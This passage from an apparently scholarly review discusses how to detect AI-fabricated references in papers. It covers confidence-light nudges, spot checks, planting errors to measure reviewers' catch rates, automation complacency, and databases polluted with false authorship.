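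Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the nudge made no difference in the three cases with sound advice, the gain in the flawed cases was about 15 points. The score doesn't show how many of the planted errors physicians caught. In the first trial, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points, so the nudge may reverse about half of that drop, but the confidence interval is wide and the two trials used different models.

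The nudge may have worked without making physicians more vigilant. A red light beside bad advice is a second opinion, so a physician who simply followed it would have done better. Warren and colleagues found that people also follow confidence labels unrelated to whether an answer is right. A green light on wrong advice could therefore do harm, and the three LLMs might all miss the same error. A group that saw only ChatGPT's general accuracy would help show whether a reminder that it makes mistakes is enough.

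### Spot checks and planted errors

An editor cannot learn from any of these measures how many errors a particular group of reviewers misses. One way to find out is a spot check, in which someone thoroughly checks a few references chosen at random. This works well on papers with many fabricated references. In the paper on urinary surgery, where 18 of the 30 references were fabricated, five random lookups would have had an over 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. But most affected papers contain only one or two fabricated references. If one reference in 50 is fabricated, five lookups have a 10 per cent chance of finding it.

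Spot checks are also a slow way to measure a catch rate, because fabrications are rare. If 0.27 per cent of references are fabricated, an editor who rechecked 1,000 would find two or three, far too few to judge how well anyone checks.

Planting errors solves this problem. Suppose an editor adds one fabricated reference to each of 50 manuscripts and the reviewers report 15 of them. Their catch rate is 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 19 to 44. If they also report six fabrications that were already in the manuscripts, there were probably about 20 of these (6/0.3), and about 14 remain undetected.

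The estimate is sound only if planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones. Shi and colleagues argue that theirs are, because GPTZero caught 72 per cent of both kinds. But some of the other systems they tested caught more of the made-up errors than the real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 99 per cent of the made-up errors and 75 per cent of the real ones, and Mixtral caught 67 and 20 per cent. An editor who planted errors like these could greatly overestimate how many real errors reviewers catch. It would be safer to plant references that an LLM had actually invented for someone.

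Planted errors might also make reviewers look harder. A reviewer who knows that every manuscript contains one fake among its 50 references will find it after about 25 lookups on average, whereas finding a fake that nobody planted takes six hours of searching. Nobody appears to have tested whether planting errors changes how reviewers behave. Journals would have to tell reviewers about the tests, and editors would have to remove every planted reference before publication. Conferences could run such a study, since NeurIPS already conducts randomised experiments on its review process with ethics board approval.

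### Objections to relying on tools

People may check even less once software does it for them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

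This loss would hardly matter for existence checks. If software catches 95 per cent of fabricated references and reviewers would have caught 15 per cent of the rest, the share caught falls only from about 96 to 95 per cent when reviewers stop looking. The loss would matter more if reviewers see "verified" beside a reference and assume someone has also checked the claim. A label such as "this paper exists" would be less misleading.

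False entries in the databases are a more serious threat to the tools. 机器之心's *恶劣骗局！AI垃圾论文乱加大佬作者，Hinton、李飞飞、LeCun、吴恩达等中招* (2026), a Chinese report on an investigation by Times Higher Education, describes journals that publish AI-written papers under the names of famous researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li. Alan Said, a computer scientist in Gothenburg, learned from a Google Scholar alert that one such paper carried his name. After he complained, the journal replaced his name with someone else's, and two days later with a third person's.

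RefChecker's rule about finding a dedicated page doesn't help here, because these papers exist and have one, and only their authorship is false. Some authors in the literature may not exist. Maiberg (2026) reports in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* on apparent researchers with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. Errors can also build up inside a tool. CiteAudit stores references it has verified and accepts close matches without another search, so one wrong approval could let the same fake through again.

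People named in a false reference can often recognise it at once, as Said and Williamson did. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes how the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to Sarah Richardson about a hallucinated citation involving her work. Databases could automatically notify the people cited, although this wouldn't help when the named author is also invented.

A real but irrelevant source passes every existence check, and screening may make such sources more common. An author whose fabricated reference triggers a warning can delete the claim, find evidence for it or paste in a real paper with a suitable title. Pasting in a paper is quickest, and the software cannot distinguish it from a genuine correction.
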